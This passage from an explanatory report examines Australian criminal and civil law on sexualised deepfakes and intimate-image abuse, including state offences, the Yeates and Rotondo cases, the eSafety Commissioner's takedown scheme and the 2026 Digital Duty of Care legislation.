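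The Senate committee recommended that governments develop matching offences for creating deepfakes across the country, and the federal government agreed to keep working on this with the states. So far the states have legislated separately.

| Jurisdiction | Making a sexualised deepfake of an adult without sharing it |
|---|---|
| Commonwealth | Not an offence under the 2024 Act |
| Victoria | A crime since before the 2024 federal Act |
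| South Australia | A crime since 3 November 2025, with a maximum of two years, but only for wholly artificial content |
| New South Wales | A crime since 16 February 2026, with a maximum of three years |
| Queensland | Proposed offence, with a maximum of three years for adults and 18 months for children (October 2026) |
| Western Australia, Tasmania, Australian Capital Territory, Northern Territory | Not a crime as of September 2025, according to Henry |

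The case for change in New South Wales came partly from a parliamentary research paper, *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW*, which concluded that the state's 2017 offences did not prohibit creating deepfakes. It also found that they might not cover showing someone a deepfake or using one to threaten someone in person, so the 2017 reform may have achieved less on these points than its wording suggested. The state's new offence covers audio as well as images. Dundas Lawyers quote the bill as covering a person who intentionally alters an image of someone into an intimate one without consent, knowing that the person does not consent or being reckless about it. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Deepfake Image and Audio-Based Intimate Image Offences in New South Wales* gives the date the offence took effect.

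By contrast, South Australia's *Summary Offences (Humiliating, Degrading or Invasive Depictions) Amendment Act 2025* requires the accused to prove that the person depicted consented in writing. Prosecutors do not have to prove anything about consent. The law also covers some non-sexual fakes, such as a video that shows a real person being assaulted. For sexual images that purport to show someone under 17, the maximum sentence rises to four years.

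The South Australian offence does exclude content that "incorporates" a real image, because the state already had offences for edited photos. But those offences were described in parliament as bans on distributing such images (Parliament of South Australia, 2025). A person who pastes a real photo of a woman's face onto a naked body and keeps the result without sharing it may therefore fall outside both sets of laws. It is also unclear whether a nudify tool's output "incorporates" the photo that the user uploaded.

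The Queensland Government (2026) announced in April that it would criminalise both altered and wholly artificial images, which would avoid that problem. *New Queensland laws ironing out a legal loophole on pornographic 'deepfakes'* (Cedar News, 2026) lists the proposed penalties.

### The first federal prosecution

William Yeates, a law student from Adelaide, was the first person prosecuted under the 2024 Act. Between October 2024 and February 2025, when he was 18, he took photos from a young woman's social media account, used AI to turn them into degrading sexual images and videos, and posted them online with offensive captions. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to two counts of the seven-year offence, which applies to people who both make and transmit the material. He also admitted two counts of using a carriage service to harass or cause offence and one of making personal data available.

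The source photos in this case were ordinary ones, as in the prosecutors' example from 2024. One was the victim's Year 12 graduation photo, which she first saw on a pornographic website. "These images of me were fake, but the impact they had is painfully real," she told the court, as Mamamia reported in *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026). The prosecutor asked for a sentence that included "some actual custody", mainly to deter others.

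On 27 October 2026 Judge Anne Barnett sentenced Yeates to two years and three months in prison, but suspended the whole term on condition that he enter a three-year, $500 good behaviour bond. According to The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026), she called the offending particularly serious because the material could reach a very large audience and stay online indefinitely. She counted his youth, guilty plea, remorse, treatment, clean record and mental health diagnoses in his favour. She also ordered him to pay the victim's medical expenses and give up his phone and laptop.

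The sentence suggests that judges will not treat the seven-year maximum as a starting point for young first offenders, although one case with an early guilty plea is weak evidence of how courts will use the Act. According to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026), the judge found "no malicious motive" and accepted that Yeates had irrationally believed he was in a relationship with the victim. If the offence had required an intent to harm her, he might have contested the charge on that basis. Because the 2024 Act bases the offence on consent, his motive could affect only the sentence.

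## The eSafety Commissioner's civil penalty scheme and duties on technology companies

Judge Barnett sentenced Yeates about 20 months after his offending ended. Victims usually want images taken down much sooner, and a conviction does not by itself remove them from a website. Victims can seek removal through the eSafety Commissioner, who runs a separate civil scheme.

### From a takedown proposal to a civil scheme

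In 2015 the communications regulator could order content off Australian websites only if it was "prohibited" under the national classification rules, and invasion of privacy was not a ground for removal under those rules. In their submission to the New South Wales privacy inquiry, Henry and colleagues asked for the takedown power to cover content that seriously invades someone's privacy. They also supported an independent regulator that could bring proceedings on a victim's behalf, and a tribunal for people who could not afford to go to court.

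The Senate committee took up part of this in February 2016, recommending that the federal government consider letting an agency issue takedown notices for intimate images. The government chose the Children's eSafety Commissioner, whose office already handled cyberbullying complaints, and widened the role to include adults. It then consulted on the scheme through the Department of Communications and the Arts' *Civil penalties regime for non-consensual sharing of intimate images* (2017). The paper cited Henry and Powell's first survey and, on perpetrators' motives, the 2015 submission. It proposed that the prohibition not require intent to harm, but that the commissioner could consider malice and harm when deciding how to respond.

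Martin (2017), *Civil penalties regime for non-consensual sharing of intimate images*, addressed how the scheme could deal with altered images. Noelle Martin, a law student, had endured about five years of abuse involving such images. The OAIC, the national privacy regulator, called the proposal "a very positive step" in its *Discussion paper on the prohibition of the non-consensual sharing of intimate images*. But it would have preferred a general regime within the Privacy Act, because separate schemes for specific activities could make privacy law "piecemeal". Henry and colleagues had used the same word to criticise the existing law.

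The *Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images) Act 2018* took effect on 1 September 2018. It prohibits posting, or threatening to post, an intimate image of someone on social media, messaging services or websites without their consent. Consent must be express, voluntary and informed. The Act covers altered images. It also covers images of someone without religious or cultural clothing that they always wear in public, such as a Muslim woman's hijab. This comes closer than the New South Wales Act to what Henry, Powell and Flynn had wanted. A person who posts such an image without knowing that the person shown always wears the clothing in public does not face a penalty, but the commissioner can still order the image's removal.

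The Act is stricter on people who share images than the test the three researchers proposed for criminal law. The commissioner does not have to prove that the person who posted the image knew, or had reason to know, that the victim did not consent. That person must point to some evidence of consent. The court decides on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial.

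Part of the definition requires the image to show the person, or appear to, in circumstances where a reasonable person would expect privacy. A similar test weakened federal criminal law against deepfakes. It seems to have caused less trouble in the civil scheme, partly because the Act makes it "immaterial whether material has been altered". According to eSafety's *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025), the commissioner's office interprets the test broadly and counts deepfakes as intimate images. The office would probably not act on a photo of someone topless at a public beach.

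### Punishment, removal and compensation

Labor, then in opposition, voted for the scheme, but its communications spokesperson, Michelle Rowland, wrote in *Legislation to criminalise image based abuse passes Senate* (2018) that civil penalties did not go "far enough in recognising the seriousness" of the conduct. Henry and her co-authors had put criminal offences first for a similar reason. The Senate added offences to the bill in February 2018. The government replaced them with its own, including the offence for private sexual material that the 2024 Act later superseded.

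The government defended civil law by arguing that victims had priorities other than prosecution. In his *Second Reading Speech* (2018), Paul Fletcher told the House of Representatives that victims and support services cared a great deal about getting images down quickly. Police had also reported that victims were often reluctant to pursue charges because a long court case could add to the harm. Mitch Fifield (2017), the communications minister, had made the same point when announcing the bill.

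This is a good argument for a removal power, but it has little bearing on whether a fine is an adequate punishment. The objection became much weaker once Parliament had provided for removal, civil penalties and criminal offences together, because a victim can ask eSafety to have an image removed and still go to the police.

Michelle Evans, a legal scholar at Curtin University, raised another objection in *Submission Regarding Civil Penalty Regime for Non-Consensual Sharing of Intimate Images*, which still applies to the scheme today. She pointed out that civil penalties go to the government and do not compensate the victim. She cited the 2015 Western Australian case over images on Facebook, in which the victim would have received nothing from a civil penalty.

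Victims who want compensation still have to sue, but since June 2025 they have had a clearer legal basis to do so. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 lets people sue over serious invasions of privacy without proving damage. The invasion must be intentional or reckless, the limit Henry and Powell had recommended for individuals in their answers to the New South Wales inquiry.

Parliament applied the same limit to corporations, although Henry and Powell had wanted them to be liable for negligence too. If a company leaks intimate photos through carelessness that falls short of recklessness, the people in them cannot use the new right to sue it. Parliament also gave journalism and law enforcement broad exemptions. The Act left victims to fund their own court cases and did not provide the tribunal that Henry and colleagues had supported.

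### How a complaint proceeds

Suppose a woman in Perth discovers that her former partner has posted a nude photo of her on a pornography website. She can report it through eSafety's online form and does not have to complain to the website first, a requirement considered in the 2017 discussion paper. She could report it even if she did not know who had posted it. Either she or the person responsible must ordinarily live in Australia.

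eSafety ranks complaints by factors such as urgency, the victim's vulnerability and whether the image is online. It gives low priority to images that people originally made to sell. Its usual first step is to ask the website informally to remove the photo, which it finds is generally faster than formal action. If the website has a history of ignoring such requests, eSafety may go straight to a removal notice.

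If a woman's former partner posts an intimate photo of her online, eSafety can send a removal notice to him, the website or the company that hosts it. The recipient has 24 hours, or longer if eSafety allows, to take all reasonable steps to remove the photo. The woman can ask for a notice even if she agreed to the posting and later changed her mind. If she never agreed, eSafety can also direct her former partner to delete the photo from his devices.

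If he refuses, eSafety can issue a formal warning or an infringement notice, accept a legally enforceable promise from him, or ask a court for an injunction or a civil penalty. It can also seek a penalty for the original post, even if he has since taken the photo down.

The current version of the scheme comes from the Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect on 23 January 2022.

| | 2018 Act | Online Safety Act 2021 |
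|---|---|---|
| Time to comply with a removal notice | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for an individual | 500 penalty units ($105,000 in 2018) | 500 penalty units ($111,000 at first) |
| Publicly naming platforms | No specific power | Allowed if images appear twice in 12 months in breach of the platform's own terms |
| Review of a refusal to order removal | Not provided for | The victim can seek review |

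The maximum penalty did not increase in 2021, but its dollar value rises when the government periodically increases the value of a penalty unit. According to eSafety's January 2025 guidance, a unit was worth $313 until 30 June 2026, which made the maximum $156,500 for an individual and $782,500 for a corporation. The current amounts are probably higher. The 2018 Act already covered altered images, so the coverage of deepfakes was not entirely new, although eSafety's *Platforms and individuals face tougher rules over image-based abuse* presented it as one of the changes.

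The scheme is weakest against sextortion by strangers. Threatening to post an image carries the same maximum penalty as posting it, but the blackmailer is often an anonymous scammer. eSafety says it generally cannot take regulatory action if the image is not online or the blackmailer has sent it only by private message. People often report sexual extortion to eSafety, so this is a serious gap.

### How well removal works

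eSafety handled 2,687 complaints about intimate images in the 2020–21 financial year and reported an 85% success rate in removing them. These figures predate the 24-hour deadline, so they suggest that many platforms were already willing to cooperate. But the success rate is the regulator's own. It does not tell a victim how many copies remain in private chats or on other websites, or how many people saw the image before it came down.

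While the civil penalty bill was before Parliament, Henry called it a "welcome development" but thought it would lead to few fines, according to SBS News' *Labor backs 'revenge porn' bill handing $100k fines to offenders*. Perpetrators often post anonymously, and many of the websites are in the United States. Henry also repeated her 2015 warning that the law cannot stop an image from spreading once it is online. eSafety's preference for informal requests fits her prediction about fines, although issuing few fines would not be a failure if images came down quickly without them.

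Henry has been directly involved in the scheme. She sits on the commissioner's expert advisory group, and according to RMIT University, she and her teams informed the development of its reporting portal, which began as a pilot in October 2017, and of a national advertising campaign. In its submission on the 2024 deepfake bill, eSafety (2024) cited several studies by Henry, Flynn, Powell and others. Henry has also advised Meta, TikTok and Google, which the commissioner regulates.

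These roles give Henry unusual knowledge of how the system works, and she has still pointed out its limits. But her criticisms in the SBS interview were about the reach of the law and the speed of the internet, not how well eSafety does its job. Someone without these ties would be a better judge of eSafety's performance.

### The Rotondo case

The case of Antonio Rotondo, a Brisbane man, shows how much enforcement can depend on whether authorities can reach the perpetrator. While living in the Philippines, he used online software to turn photos of women and girls into fake nudes. He sent images of current and former students to a Brisbane private school and uploaded others to websites he ran. According to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026), he told police that making deepfakes was "fun" and that every woman should "live in fear of a camera".

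Police arrested him in October 2023, after he travelled to the Gold Coast. Later that year he admitted breaching a court order to stop publishing the images, and the court fined him $25,000 for contempt. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay $343,500 in a civil case brought by the eSafety Commissioner. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison after a jury found him guilty of 17 offences, including stalking, distributing intimate images and distributing child exploitation material. He had already served that time while awaiting the outcome, but he stayed in custody on other charges.

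The court imposed a substantial civil penalty almost a year before the criminal sentence. The penalty may deter people who have assets and a reputation to protect, but it did not restrain Rotondo, who had defied a court order two years before it was imposed. The money was not compensation for the women and girls he targeted. Removing his images was also harder than usual because he ran some of the websites himself, so an informal request to the operator would have gone to him.

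Civil penalties and prison terms do little to protect women from other people who use nudify tools. In the criminal case, the sentencing judge said Rotondo had "absolutely no insight" into how serious his offending was. One victim told the court that women should not have to "avoid photographs or withdraw from public life" to protect themselves.

### From complaints to prevention

Takedown begins only after someone has posted an image and, in most cases, after the victim has found it. A digital duty of care would require technology companies to prevent foreseeable harm before anyone complains. Delia Rickard, a former consumer regulator, recommended such a duty in her independent review of the Online Safety Act, which the government published in February 2025.

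Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that companies will have to detect and reduce risks from harmful content and complete written risk assessments every year. The duty covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots (Telecompaper, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*).

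The possible fines are far larger than those for ignoring a removal notice. The original bill proposed a maximum of $109.2 million, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that fines under the final law could reach billions of dollars. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the House of Representatives amended the bill. This may explain the difference.

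In September 2025 the government had also promised to ban nudify tools as part of its move towards a duty of care. It is unclear how far the new law bans them. According to Henry, developing, hosting and promoting the tools was legal in Australia when the government made the promise. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had proposed making it a crime to download or supply tools designed mainly to create child sexual abuse material, including nudify apps. The government did not adopt her bill and instead put the responsibility on technology companies.

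Henry welcomed the planned ban as an important step but did not expect it to stop the abuse. If the government blocked nudify websites in Australia, people could use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. They could also find the tools in private forums or use chatbots inside messaging apps. Someone with more technical skill could adapt an open-source AI model, which leaves no website to block.

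Despite these gaps, Henry's figures suggest that a ban could reduce casual use. She cites a July 2025 study of 85 nudify websites, 18 of which had made between US$2.6 million and US$18.4 million in six months. The sites relied on mainstream services, such as Google's sign-in system and hosting or content delivery from Amazon and Cloudflare. Without such services, they would be harder to find and use, which might stop a teenager acting on impulse, though probably not a determined perpetrator.

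Henry asks companies to act at several points:

- Developers of image generators should build in safeguards against sexualised deepfakes.
- Search engines should restrict results for words such as "undress" and "nudify", or show a warning to people who search for them.
- Platforms should remove images faster and suspend the accounts responsible.
- Companies should use watermarks and other markers that identify where an image came from.
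- Companies should warn one another about suspicious activity and share "hashes", digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a known image when someone tries to upload it again.

Sharing hashes would help the woman in Perth, because other websites could block her photo without her having to find every copy. It is less effective against nudify tools, which can produce a new image each time. Search restrictions and safeguards in image generators act earlier, but they depend on companies applying them consistently. Meta prohibits ads for nudify apps, yet the company CrushAI ran more than 87,000 ads on Meta's platforms before Meta sued. This supports a legal duty with outside enforcement, since a company's own rules may not be enough.

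Henry's position has shifted since 2015, when she, Powell and Flynn wanted governments to work with internet companies on codes of conduct. By 2025 she was saying it was important to hold the companies themselves accountable.

### Education, bystanders and support

Henry has argued throughout this period that penalties and company rules will not be enough without education. While the 2018 Act was still a bill, she told SBS News that much existing training blamed the "stupidity and naivety of young girls". Her 2025 article proposes teaching young people to recognise and negotiate consent when they request, receive or share intimate images, including deepfakes. It also calls for training bystanders to challenge abuse safely and support victims.

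The anti-violence charity White Ribbon Australia had used her research to make a similar case. In its *Response to issues raised in the Discussion Paper* (2017), it cited Henry, Powell and Flynn's 2017 findings on victim-blaming and warned that people who blame victims may be less likely to step in when they see abuse. That makes education a reasonable complement to the law, but the survey measured attitudes and cannot show that lessons would change behaviour. Henry's article does not cite any trial of such programs either.

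Henry also wants well-resourced support, online and offline, for victims, bystanders and perpetrators. She and her RMIT colleague Alice Witt have built one such service, a chatbot called Umibot that gives all three groups information and general advice. A chatbot can answer at any hour and may suit someone too ashamed to speak to a person, but it cannot order a website to remove an image, so a victim may still need eSafety or the police.
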